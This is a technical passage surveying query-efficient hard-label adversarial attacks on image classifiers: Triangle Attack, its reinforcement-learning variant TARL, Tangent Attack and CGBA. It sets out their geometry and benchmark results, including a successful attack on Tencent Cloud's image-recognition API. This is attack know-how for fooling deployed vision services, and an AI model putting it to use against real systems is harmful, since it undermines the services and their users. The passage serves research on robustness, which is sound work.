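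$$d' = d\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha} = d\,(\cos\beta + \cot\alpha\,\sin\beta).$$

In any triangle the shorter side faces the smaller angle. The distortion therefore falls exactly when $\pi - \alpha - \beta < \alpha$, that is, when

$$\beta + 2\alpha > \pi.$$

If the two sides of this condition are equal, the triangle is isosceles and the candidate is as far from the source image as before. Because the attacker chooses both angles, it knows the new distortion before querying the model and needs the query only to check whether the candidate is adversarial.

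### SurFree's circle at 90 degrees

If the attacker fixes $\alpha$ and varies $\beta$, the candidates lie on a circular arc from the current image to the source image. This follows from the inscribed-angle theorem, by which all points on one side of a segment where it subtends the same angle lie on one circular arc through its two ends.

When $\alpha = 90^\circ$, the arc is a semicircle with the segment as its diameter, and the formula reduces to $d' = d\cos\beta$. This is SurFree's circle, with $\beta$ in place of $\theta$. Increasing $\alpha$ flattens the arc towards the segment, which brings the candidate nearer the source image in every direction, while decreasing it makes the arc bulge further outwards. At $\beta = 30^\circ$, for example, the distortion falls to 0.866 of its previous value if $\alpha = 90^\circ$, to 0.816 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 radian larger, and to only 0.916 if it is 0.1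 radian smaller.

Triangle Attack starts with $\alpha = 90^\circ$ and never lets it move more than 0.1 radian ($5.7^\circ$) either way, so all its arcs are close to SurFree's circle. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) also groups the two methods under random search, separate from attacks guided by a normal vector.

The triangle shows which candidates succeed if the boundary is flat. Assume that $x_t$ lies on the boundary and let $\psi$ be, as before, the angle between the line to $x_t$ and the normal within the plane. At $x_t$, the boundary makes an angle of $90^\circ - \psi$ with the line back to the source image. A candidate on the side towards which the normal leans is adversarial if the triangle's angle at $x_t$ is at least that large, which gives

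$$\beta \leq \psi + (90^\circ - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 90^\circ$ this is SurFree's condition, $\beta \leq \psi$. Raising $\alpha$ by $5^\circ$ lowers the largest successful $\beta$ by $5^\circ$.

An arc meets the flat boundary at a distance of $d\cos\psi/\sin\alpha$ from the source image. This distance is smallest when $\alpha = 90^\circ$, but moving $\alpha$ 0.1 radian away from that angle increases the distance by only 0.5%. An attack that followed each arc to the boundary would therefore have almost no reason to adjust $\alpha$. Triangle Attack stops earlier, so $\alpha$ affects how much it gains from each test.

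### Two to six queries per plane

The attack finds its first adversarial image in the same way as SurFree and then repeats the following steps.

Triangle Attack draws a random line through the source image, using only the lowest 10 per cent of frequencies in a DCT of the whole image. This line and the line from the source to the current adversarial image determine a plane. Wang and colleagues set the random line's "dimension" to three, which seems to mean that each direction combines only three wave patterns.

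The attack next tests the angle

$$\beta_0 = \max(\pi - 2\alpha,\ \pi/16).$$

The first term keeps the distortion from growing, and the second sets a minimum angle of $11.25^\circ$. If the candidate at $\beta_0$ is not adversarial, the attack tries the mirror image at $-\beta_0$. If both fail, it discards the plane.

After a success, the attack looks for a larger $\beta$ by bisecting between $\beta_0$ and the smaller of $90^\circ$ and $180^\circ - \alpha$. Beyond $90^\circ$, the candidate would lie on the far side of the source image, and beyond $180^\circ - \alpha$, the triangle would not close. The attack takes only two bisection steps, and in each step it also tests the candidate's mirror image if the candidate fails. With $\alpha = 90^\circ$, it tests $50.6^\circ$ and then either $30.9^\circ$ or $70.3^\circ$.

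Each answer also changes $\alpha$. It rises by 0.01 radian after an adversarial candidate and falls by 0.0005 radian after a failure, staying between $\pi/2 - 0.1$ and $\pi/2 + 0.1$. The steps are unequal because failures are much more common, so one success offsets 20 failures. In tests on ResNet-18, an upward step of 0.01 worked better than 0.005 or 0.05, and a ratio of 0.05 between the downward and upward steps worked best.

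### What happens to the unused distance

The planes used as examples for SurFree show the effect of such a coarse search. We assume $d = 10$ and a flat boundary, and ignore the small changes in $\alpha$ within a plane.

If $\psi = 35^\circ$, the test at $11.25^\circ$ succeeds, both candidates at $50.6^\circ$ fail, and the candidate at $30.9^\circ$ succeeds. The distortion after these four queries is 8.58, while SurFree needed about six queries to reach 8.19.

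If $\psi = 12^\circ$, only the first test succeeds, and Triangle Attack uses five queries to reach 9.81, whereas SurFree used around ten to reach 9.78. If $\psi = 5^\circ$, neither attack improves the image, which takes two queries to establish with Triangle Attack and six with SurFree.

In the plane with $\psi = 35^\circ$, Triangle Attack stops short of the boundary. The new image is 8.58 from the source image, while the boundary crosses the same line at 8.21. A binary search along that line would recover most of the difference but would take several queries. Triangle Attack instead goes straight to the next plane, where the remaining distance of 0.37 makes success easier. Suppose the next direction is perpendicular to the normal, so the plane contains no useful information about the boundary. SurFree, starting from a point on the boundary, could gain nothing there. Triangle Attack's first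 test reduces the distortion to 8.41 and moves the image 0.33 closer to the boundary along the original line. Because this is less than 0.37, the image stays adversarial, and a single query has reduced the distortion by 2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested this design by adding a binary search towards the boundary after every successful triangle. For a fixed query budget, the attack's success rate was highest with no such search and fell steadily as they added bisection steps, with the largest drop for the smallest distortions. They suggest that other geometric attacks might also do better without returning to the boundary. That doesn't follow for attacks that estimate a normal, because their probes are informative only near the boundary, where some change the label and others don't.

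### The choice of directions

Wang and colleagues measure distortion as root mean square error (RMSE), which is the Euclidean distance divided by $\sqrt{D}$. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, an RMSE of 0.01 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 3.9, and an RMSE of 0.1 to a distance of 38.8.

The Triangle Attack paper compared four versions of the attack on ResNet-18, using 200 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The percentages are the shares of images that each version brought below each threshold within 1,000 queries.

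| Where the attack draws lines and triangles | RMSE 0.1 | RMSE 0.05 | RMSE 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in pixel space | 39.5 | 17.5 | 3.0 |
| Lines in frequency space, triangles in pixel space | 97.5 | 73.0 | 22.5 |
| Both in the full frequency space | 98.5 | 85.0 | 25.5 |
| Both in the lowest 10% of frequencies | 100.0 | 94.0 | 51.5 |

The attack barely works in pixel space. Drawing the random lines in frequency space accounts for most of the improvement at the two looser thresholds. At RMSE 0.01, further restricting the lines to low frequencies doubles the success rate. Using a larger share of the frequencies generally gave worse results.

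Wang and colleagues also credit building the triangles in frequency space, which they present as new. There is no geometric reason for this to help, because the DCT in its usual normalised form is a rotation of the space of images. It preserves lengths and angles, so a triangle has the same shape before and after the transform. The second and third versions nevertheless differ by 12 percentage points at RMSE 0.05, presumably because of some other difference, such as how each version samples its lines or handles pixel values outside the permitted range.

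Pixel space and the full frequency space have the same number of dimensions, yet success at RMSE 0.01 is 3.0 per cent in pixel space and 25.5 per cent in frequency space, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation either. A more likely reason is that the normal has a few large components in frequency space and is spread more evenly over the pixels. This would also explain why success fell as Wang and colleagues increased the dimension of the lines from 1 to 10. A direction built from a few wave patterns has, on average, the same squared component along the normal as a direction built from many, but the component varies more. That variation helps an attack that can discard a poor plane after two queries, because it needs only an occasional large angle and uses few queries on the other planes.

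### A test on a commercial service

Wang and colleagues, four of whom list Tencent as an affiliation, also attacked Tencent Cloud's image-recognition API. Because calls were expensive, they used only 20 images and at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how many images each attack brought under the threshold within 200, 500 and 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Estimates the normal | RMSE 0.05 | RMSE 0.01 |
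|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | no | 15 / 17 / 17 | 8 / 12 / 13 |
| SurFree | no | 12 / 12 / 13 | 5 / 8 / 10 |
| GeoDA | yes | 13 / 14 / 14 | 3 / 7 / 12 |
| QEBA | yes | 11 / 11 / 12 | 3 / 8 / 9 |
| HopSkipJump | yes | 6 / 6 / 8 | 2 / 5 / 6 |

Triangle Attack's lead was clearest at 200 queries under the stricter threshold, where it succeeded on eight images and SurFree, the next best, on five. By 1,000 queries GeoDA was only one image behind. The researchers write that Triangle Attack achieved more in 500 queries than any rival in 1,000. That holds at RMSE 0.05, but at RMSE 0.01 its 500-query result only tied GeoDA's 1,000-query result, at 12 images each. With 20 images, a difference of one or two is weak evidence that one attack is better. The test does show that Triangle Attack works on a deployed service whose model the attacker has never seen, often within a few hundred queries.

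Doubling the query budget from 500 to 1,000 let Triangle Attack succeed on one more image at the stricter threshold and no more at the looser one. This result matters for judging a later attempt to make the attack faster.

### Learning the angle instead of fixing a rule

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, object to the rule for $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues justify the rule with a proposition that, for the same $\beta$, a smaller $\alpha$ makes it easier to find an adversarial image and a larger $\alpha$ gives a smaller distortion. The claim about distortion follows from the formula for $d'$. Reducing $\alpha$ while $\beta$ stays fixed moves the candidate outward along a straight ray from the source image, so the claim about finding an adversarial image assumes that points further out on the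 ray are more likely to be adversarial. This is true of a flat boundary but can fail if the ray enters an adversarial region and leaves it again.

Meng and colleagues draw two such cases. In the first, the attack finds an adversarial candidate, raises $\alpha$, produces an image that the classifier labels correctly, and lowers $\alpha$ again. It ends with a mediocre result although a better value of $\alpha$ exists. In the second, more extreme case, the first candidate fails and the rule keeps lowering $\alpha$, moving further from an adversarial region that a higher $\alpha$ would have reached. They conclude that the attack can use up its whole budget this way.

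The counterexamples refute the proposition as a general claim, but the harm is smaller than they suggest because $\alpha$ is limited. At $\beta = 30^\circ$, the permitted values of $\alpha$ put the candidate's distortion between 0.816 and 0.916 of the old distortion. At the minimum $\beta$ of $11.25^\circ$, the range is from 0.96 to about 1. The rule can go wrong only if the boundary crosses the ray twice within that short stretch. The attack also abandons a plane after two failures, so it cannot use all its queries on one bad plane. The lowered $\alpha$ carries over to the next plane, but the boundary has a different cross-section there.

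Their replacement, Triangle Attack with Reinforcement Learning (TARL), keeps the random planes and the search for $\beta$ and changes only how the attack picks $\alpha$. It uses Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error which action pays off best in each state. Here the states are the possible values of $\alpha$, in small steps between a minimum and a maximum, and the actions are to raise or lower it. A table holds an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each query, the standard update rule is

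$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + g\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new state, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ a factor that discounts later rewards. The attack usually takes the action with the highest value in the table, and sometimes a fixed alternative.

The paper defines the reward in two incompatible ways. In the text, an adversarial candidate with distortion $\ell_2$ gets a reward of $1/\ell_2$, and a failure gets 0. The pseudocode gives $-\ell_2$ for an adversarial candidate and still 0 for a failure. This would make every success worse than a failure, so only the version in the text matches the aim of the attack. The table records only which values of $\alpha$ have worked so far, although Meng and colleagues say that the method learns the shape of the boundary.

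They gave TARL 500 queries and Triangle Attack 1,000, and ran both on 1,000 images for each classifier. The nine ImageNet classifiers included older convolutional networks and newer designs such as vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images, they attacked an ordinary network and one defended by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. A diffusion model, which generates images from noise, supported this training. Success rates are percentages, with Triangle Attack first in each pair.

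| RMSE threshold | TARL's average difference, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.4 points | 5.3 / 5.1 | 1.7 / 1.8 |
| 0.05 | −3.1 points | 55.6 / 54.8 | 20.3 / 19.5 |
| 0.1 | −1.1 points | 88.4 / 88.3 | 63.1 / 61.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.6 points | 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.8 / 99.8 |

TARL thus comes close to the original attack's success rate with half the queries, but it falls further behind when the permitted distortion is small. Its small lead at RMSE 0.5 has little practical value because that limit allows a typical pixel value to change by half the brightness range. The defence lowers the success of both attacks by similar amounts, so these results give no evidence that a learned $\alpha$ helps against a hardened network.

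Meng and colleagues never ran Triangle Attack with 500 queries, so their results can't show whether Q-learning reduced the number of queries needed. The original attack may do almost as well with 500 queries as with 1,000, as it did on Tencent Cloud. If so, much of the apparent saving comes from giving the original attack 500 extra queries that barely improved its results.

### The minimum angle and the stall

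Triangle Attack progresses quickly at first and then slows sharply. With 10,000 queries, it brought fewer than 60 per cent of images under RMSE 0.01 on ResNet-18. Reza and colleagues found that its median distortion on ResNet50 fell only from 6.26 to 4.73 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. Wang and colleagues accept a worse final result in exchange for not estimating gradients, and propose switching to an attack that does. But SurFree doesn't estimate gradients either, and its median distortion in Reza and colleagues' test kept falling, to 0.97.

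The fixed minimum of $\pi/16$ for $\beta$ may help explain the difference. This is an inference from the geometry. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues report a run with a different minimum. For an image on a flat boundary, the condition derived earlier gives the smallest $\psi$ at which the first test in a plane can succeed.

| $\alpha$ | First angle tested | Smallest $\psi$ that passes | Cut in distortion from that test |
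|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7° (maximum) | 11.25° | 17.0° | 3.9% |
| 90° | 11.25° | 11.25° | 1.9% |
| 84.3° (minimum) | 11.5° | 5.7° | none |

Repeated failures push $\alpha$ towards its minimum, which makes the test easier to pass but also shrinks the reduction in distance. At the minimum, the attack tests only a sideways move at constant distance, like those of the Boundary Attack.

As with SurFree, each success makes the typical $\psi$ in later planes smaller. Suppose the attack draws its directions from a tenth of the dimensions, about 15,000, and the normal is spread evenly over them. When the cosine between the line and the normal is 0.1, about one plane in 70 has a $\psi$ above $11.25^\circ$. When the cosine has doubled to 0.2 and the distortion has halved, fewer than one plane in a million does. Real directions should do better than this, since the normal probably has some large components,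 and an image inside the adversarial region has distance to spare. But neither of these effects removes the minimum angle. Once the spare distance has fallen below about 4 per cent of $d$, a plane with a very small $\psi$ can no longer pass the test at $90^\circ$.

SurFree's smallest test angle starts at almost the same value, $10^\circ$, but shrinks by 2 per cent after every failed plane, reaching $1.3^\circ$ after 100 failures in a row. SurFree can therefore continue with small improvements that Triangle Attack would skip.

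Another possible cause is the low-frequency subspace, which may exclude the closest adversarial image. The size of the subspace alone seems an unlikely explanation, because CGBA, which does estimate the normal, reached a median distortion of 0.59 with about a sixteenth of the DCT coefficients in the tests by Reza and colleagues. A direct test would be to run Triangle Attack with a minimum angle that shrinks after failures, as SurFree's does, and leave everything else unchanged. TARL doesn't provide that test, because it replaces the rule for $\alpha$ and keeps a fixed lower limit on $\beta$.

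## Tangent Attack: a better step from the same gradient estimate

Unlike SurFree and Triangle Attack, Tangent Attack estimates the boundary's normal. It uses the same estimation method as HopSkipJump and changes only the step that follows. HopSkipJump steps along the estimated normal, but Ma and colleagues show that a step of the same length in a different direction leads to a closer boundary point. They compute this direction from the existing estimate, without extra queries.

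### Why the best step ends at a tangent point

Let $\hat n$ be the estimated normal at the current boundary point $x_b$, with $x_s$ and $d$ as before. The attacker moves from $x_b$ to an adversarial point $k$ and searches the line from $k$ to $x_s$ for the boundary crossing. All points on the same line through $x_s$ lead to the same crossing, so the result depends only on the direction from $x_s$ to $k$.

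The attacker can't move arbitrarily far from $x_b$ because the adversarial region may end. Ma and colleagues therefore imagine a sphere of radius $R$ around $x_b$ and keep the half on the adversarial side. This virtual hemisphere is a guess at how far the example can move and stay adversarial. HopSkipJump moves to the top of the hemisphere, $x_b + R\hat n$.

Suppose for now that the boundary is flat and the estimate is exact. As before, $\psi$ is the angle between the normal and the line from $x_s$ to $x_b$. If the attacker turns this line by an angle $\theta$ towards the normal, it crosses the boundary at a distance of

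$$\frac{d\cos\psi}{\cos(\psi-\theta)}$$

from the source image. With $\theta = 0$ this is the old distortion $d$, and with $\theta = \psi$ it is $d\cos\psi$, the smallest possible. The attacker should therefore turn the line as far towards $\psi$ as the hemisphere allows. The line that turns furthest while still reaching the sphere is the one that just touches it. A tangent is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact, so the source image, the boundary point and the tangent point form a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse $d$ and one side $R$. This gives

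$$\sin\theta = \frac{R}{d}.$$

The tangent point is the best choice as long as $\theta \leq \psi$, that is, $R \leq d\sin\psi$. With a larger $R$, the line would turn past the normal and the tangent point would lie on the source image's side of the boundary.

In three or more dimensions, infinitely many lines from the source image touch the sphere, and their points of contact form a ring. The theorem of Ma and colleagues identifies the best of them as the one furthest from the boundary, which is the solution of

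$$\max_k\ \hat n^\top(k-x_b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (k-x_b)^\top(x_s-k)=0,\quad \|k-x_b\|=R,\quad \hat n^\top(k-x_b)\ge 0.$$

The first constraint makes $k$ a tangent point, the second places it on the sphere, and the third keeps it on the adversarial side. The solution lies in the plane that contains $\hat n$ and the line to the source image.

The proof relies on symmetry. For any point $k$ in the solid half-ball but outside this plane, the mirror image of $k$ across the plane is also in the half-ball. Because the half-ball is convex, it also contains the midpoint between them, which is the projection of $k$ onto the plane. The line from the source image $x_s$ through $k$ crosses the boundary at some point, and the line from $x_s$ through the midpoint crosses it at that point's projection. Projecting onto a plane that contains $x_s$ can't increase the distance from $x_s$, so the midpoint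 does at least as well as $k$. The attacker can therefore ignore everything outside the plane, however many dimensions the image has.

### The closed form and the search for a radius

Let $w$ be the unit vector that runs along the boundary from $x_b$ towards the point directly opposite the source image. To find it, the attacker removes from $x_s - x_b$ its component along $\hat n$ and rescales the rest to length 1. The tangent point is then

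$$k = x_b + R\big[\cos(\psi-\theta)\,w + \sin(\psi-\theta)\,\hat n\big],$$

where $\cos\psi = \hat n^\top(x_b - x_s)/d$ and $\theta = \arcsin(R/d)$.

In iteration $t$ the attack starts with $R = d/\sqrt{t}$, the same length that HopSkipJump tries first. It computes the tangent point $k$ and submits it to the classifier. If $k$ is not adversarial, the attack halves $R$ and tests the new tangent point. Once it finds an adversarial tangent point, it clips the pixel values to the permitted range and runs the binary search towards the source image. Each halving takes one query, compared with a hundred or more for the probes. In the first iteration $R = d$, so the sphere passes through the source image, which is also the tangent point. That test always fails, so the search effectively starts at $R = d/2$.

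The theorem covers only a single step of the attack. Chen and colleagues prove that HopSkipJump's updates converge, but only for an attacker who knows the exact gradient and shortens the steps slightly faster than $d/\sqrt{t}$. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the Tangent Attack paper, describes attacks that move along the boundary as lacking convergence guarantees.

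### A worked example

Suppose the boundary point is at $(0, 0)$ and the boundary runs along the horizontal axis, with the adversarial region above it. The source image is at $(8, -6)$, so the initial distortion is 10. The closest adversarial point is $(8, 0)$, which is 6 away from the source image. Let $R = 5$.

HopSkipJump moves straight up to $(0, 5)$. The line from there to the source image drops 11 units while it moves 8 to the right, and crosses the boundary at about $(3.64, 0)$. The new distortion is

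$$\tfrac{6}{11}\sqrt{8^2 + 11^2} \approx 7.42.$$

For the tangent step, $\sin\theta = 5/10$, so $\theta = 30^\circ$. Since $\cos\psi = 6/10$, the angle $\psi$ is $53.13^\circ$ and $\psi - \theta = 23.13^\circ$. The tangent point is therefore

$$k = 5\,(\cos 23.13^\circ,\ \sin 23.13^\circ) \approx (4.60,\ 1.96).$$

The line from this point to the source image crosses the boundary at about $(5.44, 0)$, and the distortion falls to $6/\cos 23.13^\circ \approx 6.52$. Both attacks move 5 units from the boundary point, but HopSkipJump turns the line to the source image by only $17.1^\circ$.

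The advantage depends on both attacks using the same radius, which they don't always do. In the first iteration, HopSkipJump tries $R = 10$. On this flat boundary the point $(0, 10)$ is adversarial, so HopSkipJump accepts it and ends at 6.71. Tangent Attack fails at $R = 10$, halves the radius to 5 and ends at 6.52. In the fourth iteration both attacks start at $R = 5$, so the same configuration would produce the full gap between 7.42 and 6.52.

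### The tangent point lies on SurFree's circle

The lines from $k$ to $x_b$ and $x_s$ meet at a right angle. By the converse of Thales's theorem, $k$ therefore lies on the circle whose diameter joins the source image and the boundary point, which is the circle that SurFree searches. In the example, this circle has its centre at $(4, -3)$ and a radius of 5, which happens to equal $R$. The distance from the centre to the tangent point is $\sqrt{0.60^2 + 4.96^2} = 5$, which matches the radius.

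In the notation of Maho and colleagues, the tangent point is $z^\star(\theta)$ with $\sin\theta = R/d$. Halving $R$ therefore moves the test point back along the circle towards the boundary point. Tangent Attack stops at the first adversarial point it tests, here at $30^\circ$, and then searches in a straight line towards the source image. A search that continued along the circle would reach the boundary at $53.13^\circ$, where the distortion is 6. Reza and colleagues later based CGBA on that search.

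For a given $R$, the plane contains only two tangent points, one on each side of the line to the source image. The estimated normal determines the plane and the side, but its exact angle within the plane doesn't affect the tangent step, though it does affect HopSkipJump's step. Suppose the estimate in the example points along $(0.6, 0.8)$, at a right angle to the line to the source image, instead of straight up. HopSkipJump then moves to $(3, 4)$ and ends at 6.71, while the tangent point and its result of 6.52 stay the same.

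This second case is closer to a real attack. According to the formula of Li and colleagues, an estimate from 100 probes in the full pixel space is mostly random noise, so it is almost perpendicular to any fixed line, including the line to the source image. HopSkipJump then turns this line by about $\arctan(R/d)$ and Tangent Attack by about $\arcsin(R/d)$. At $R = d/2$ the angles are $26.6^\circ$ and $30^\circ$. At $R = d/5$, the starting radius in iteration 25, they are $11.3^\circ$ and $11.5^\circ$, so the two steps are nearly the same.

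Another difference may matter more when the gradient estimate is poor. A tangent point lies $\sqrt{d^2 - R^2}$ from the source image, always closer than the boundary point $x_b$, so the distortion is certain to fall if the tangent point is adversarial. HopSkipJump's point is usually further away than $x_b$, and the search back from it may also end further away. Suppose that the true boundary makes $\psi$ only $10^\circ$ in the chosen plane and that the estimate is perpendicular to the line. With $R = d$, HopSkipJump turns the line by $45^\circ$, far past the best angle, and the distortion rises by 20 per cent. Tangent Attack halves the radius to $d/8$ and reduces the distortion by 1.4 per cent. Ma and colleagues don't discuss this effect, and no experiment in their paper isolates it.

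### The semi-ellipsoid version for curved boundaries

If the boundary bends upwards, into the adversarial side, it may pass above the tangent point. The attack can halve $R$ until the point is adversarial, but Ma and colleagues argue that a small radius slows progress. Their Generalized Tangent Attack replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid, with radius $L$ along the estimated normal and radius $S$ along the boundary. They set $L = R$ and control the shape with the ratio $r = L/S$, where $r = 1$ gives the original hemisphere. A larger $r$ makes the shape narrower but keeps its height the same. This raises the tangent point, so the boundary can bend further before it passes above the point.

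The calculation again takes place in the plane of $\hat n$ and the source image. With the boundary point at the origin, let the source image have coordinates $(x_0, z_0)$, measured along $w$ and $\hat n$. The tangent point $(x_k, z_k)$ must lie on the ellipse $x^2/S^2 + z^2/L^2 = 1$, and the tangent there must pass through the source image. Two points satisfy both conditions, and the one with positive height is

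$$z_k = \frac{L^2S^2z_0 + L^2x_0\sqrt{L^2x_0^2 + S^2z_0^2 - L^2S^2}}{L^2x_0^2 + S^2z_0^2}, \qquad x_k = \frac{S^2\,(L^2 - z_0z_k)}{L^2x_0}.$$

As $r$ grows, the ellipse shrinks to a vertical line and the tangent point approaches $(0, L)$, the point HopSkipJump steps to. The ratio therefore controls the compromise between the two steps. The table shows the results of the steps in the worked example with $R = L = 5$, for the flat boundary and for the boundary $z = x^2/10$, whose radius of curvature at the boundary point is 5.

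| Step | Point tested | Distortion, flat boundary | Distortion, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere ($r = 1$) | (4.60, 1.96) | 6.52 | 8.58, after one halving |
| Semi-ellipsoid, $r = 1.1$ | (4.02, 2.33) | 6.65 | 8.67 |
| Semi-ellipsoid, $r = 1.5$ | (2.49, 3.32) | 6.97 | 8.53 |
| HopSkipJump | (0, 5) | 7.42 | 8.52 |
| Closest adversarial point | – | 6.00 | 8.51 |

On the curved boundary, the hemisphere's first tangent point is not adversarial, because the point is 1.96 high and the boundary there is 2.11. The semi-ellipsoid with $r = 1.5$ avoids the halving and does slightly better, but HopSkipJump does just as well. All four steps end within 2 per cent of the best possible distortion. A bend of this size removes the advantage the tangent point has on a flat boundary.

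Ma and colleagues used $r = 1.1$ on ImageNet and $r = 1.5$ on CIFAR-10. Varying the ratio between 1 and 2 hardly changed the results of targeted attacks on an ImageNet network.

### A test of the step alone

Differences in results between Tangent Attack and HopSkipJump should come from the step, because both attacks use the same number of probes and the same stopping rule for the binary search. HopSkipJump and both versions of Tangent Attack also share one settings file in the official code, machanic's *TangentAttack* on GitHub.

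Ma and colleagues attacked four undefended networks on each of two datasets. They used 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives mean distortions on ImageNet, with HopSkipJump first in each pair and the hemisphere version of Tangent Attack second.

| Network | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries |
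|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.30 / 80.33 | 30.43 / 25.57 | 57.30 / 52.52 | 7.97 / 7.79 |
| Inception-v4 | 93.92 / 78.68 | 30.96 / 25.96 | 63.73 / 58.62 | 8.91 / 8.91 |
| SENet-154 | 63.49 / 55.26 | 16.26 / 13.88 | 38.04 / 35.69 | 4.84 / 4.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.09 / 57.97 | 16.91 / 15.41 | 27.44 / 26.78 | 4.02 / 4.11 |

In targeted attacks, the new step lowers the mean distortion on every network. At 1,000 queries, the reduction ranges from 8 per cent on ResNet-101 to 16 per cent on Inception-v4. On the two Inception networks, Tangent Attack needed about 8,000 queries to reach the distortion that HopSkipJump reached with 10,000. Ma and colleagues also plotted 20 images, one from every 50, and report that the improvement held for each of them. The changes are still conspicuous at small query budgets, since a distortion of 57.97 in these 299 by 299 pixel images means a typical change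 of about 29 grey levels out of 255.

Tangent Attack's relative lead over HopSkipJump in targeted attacks is about the same at 10,000 queries as at 1,000. About five iterations fit into the first 1,000 queries, so most of the lead comes from the first few steps. This fits the geometry, in which the two steps differ noticeably only while $R$ is a large fraction of $d$. HopSkipJump was also especially slow at first, possibly because its early steps turn the line too far. After 300 queries on Inception-v3, its mean targeted distortion was 111.6, almost the same as the Boundary Attack's 111.8, while Tangent Attack's was 103.8.

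In untargeted attacks the early lead is smaller and fades. By 10,000 queries the differences are within about 2 per cent. Tangent Attack is slightly behind on ResNet-101, but its median there is slightly better, at 3.20 against 3.24 for HopSkipJump, so the two are best regarded as equal. Ma and colleagues attribute Tangent Attack's better results in targeted attacks to smoother boundaries around the target class, whereas Reza and colleagues expect those boundaries to bend more sharply.

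On CIFAR-10 the choice of step made almost no difference. In targeted attacks at 1,000 queries, Tangent Attack's distortion was 1 to 3 per cent lower, for example 2.56 against 2.60 on WRN-28. At 10,000 queries it was slightly higher on all four networks. In untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries, the results differed by about 1 per cent or less in either direction, perhaps partly because these attacks were already close to the smallest distortion they could reach, so a better step could improve little.

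The semi-ellipsoid and hemisphere versions gave nearly the same results. On ImageNet, the semi-ellipsoid version was usually slightly worse in targeted attacks and slightly better in untargeted ones. On ResNet-101, for instance, it reached 58.32 in targeted attacks at 1,000 queries and 4.02 in untargeted attacks at 10,000.

The theorem applies only to Euclidean distance. When Ma and colleagues measured distortion by the largest change to any pixel value, they found that the attacks performed similarly overall, and they acknowledged this as a limitation. The tangent step sometimes did clearly worse. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-101 with 10,000 queries, for example, the mean largest change was 0.044 for Tangent Attack and 0.028 for HopSkipJump.

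The experiments can't show whether estimating the normal is worth the queries it uses, because every version of Tangent Attack estimates it. Ma and colleagues left SurFree out of the comparison because they said it doesn't support targeted attacks, although the SurFree paper describes how to start one from an image of the target class. However, one of their ablations varied the initial number of probes. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, starting with fewer than 100 generally gave lower distortions because it saved queries. The estimate was too poor only at five probes, where the attack did worse than with 30. Maho and colleagues had observed something similar about HopSkipJump when they argued for using no probes.

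### Adding the tangent step to QEBA-S

Any attack that follows HopSkipJump's sequence of probes, step and binary search can use the tangent step. Ma and colleagues tested this with QEBA-S, one of three variants of QEBA. QEBA-S draws each probe as a small random image and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. Li and colleagues chose these smooth probes because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

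Combining Tangent Attack with QEBA-S changes only the direction of the step taken after the gradient estimate. Ma and colleagues report results for targeted attacks on the same four ImageNet networks. In each pair of results, QEBA-S alone comes first.

| Network | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 100.30 / 104.49 | 79.60 / 75.62 | 35.19 / 33.11 | 18.41 / 17.80 |
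| Inception-v4 | 97.77 / 101.85 | 77.35 / 73.84 | 35.28 / 33.29 | 19.00 / 18.74 |
| SENet-154 | 72.83 / 76.55 | 55.37 / 52.27 | 21.99 / 20.61 | 11.21 / 11.02 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.57 / 78.71 | 57.93 / 53.92 | 23.21 / 21.20 | 11.47 / 10.77 |

From 1,000 queries onwards, the tangent step improves the result on every network, by 5 to 7 per cent at first and 1 to 6 per cent at the end. At 300 queries, it makes the result 4 to 5 per cent worse on all four. Ma and colleagues don't explain this early loss, which counts against the idea that the tangent step always helps most at the start.

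The choice of probes had a larger effect than the choice of step. On Inception-v3, switching only to the tangent step lowered HopSkipJump's final targeted distortion from 30.43 to 25.57. Using QEBA-S's smooth probes with HopSkipJump's original step lowered it to 18.41, and adding the tangent step to those probes lowered it by only another 0.6.

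## CGBA: the circle search in a plane chosen by an estimated normal

CGBA, the "curvature-aware geometric black-box attack" of Reza and colleagues, follows the circle until it meets the decision boundary, whereas Tangent Attack tests one or a few points on SurFree's circle and then searches in a straight line. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, classify hard-label attacks by the shape of the search path and how the attacker chooses it. CGBA combines SurFree's curved path with the kind of estimated normal that HopSkipJump and GeoDA use. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) calls CGBA and its targeted variant, CGBA-H, the state of the art.

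### One iteration of the attack

CGBA finds its first boundary point along a random direction from the source image. In iteration $t$, it estimates the normal $\hat n$ at the current boundary point as GeoDA does, by rescaling the signed sum of $N_t$ small Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation 0.0002. Chen and colleagues prove for HopSkipJump's version that, as the perturbations shrink, the expected estimate points in the direction of the true gradient. The remaining error is therefore mostly random scatter, which more perturbations would reduce.

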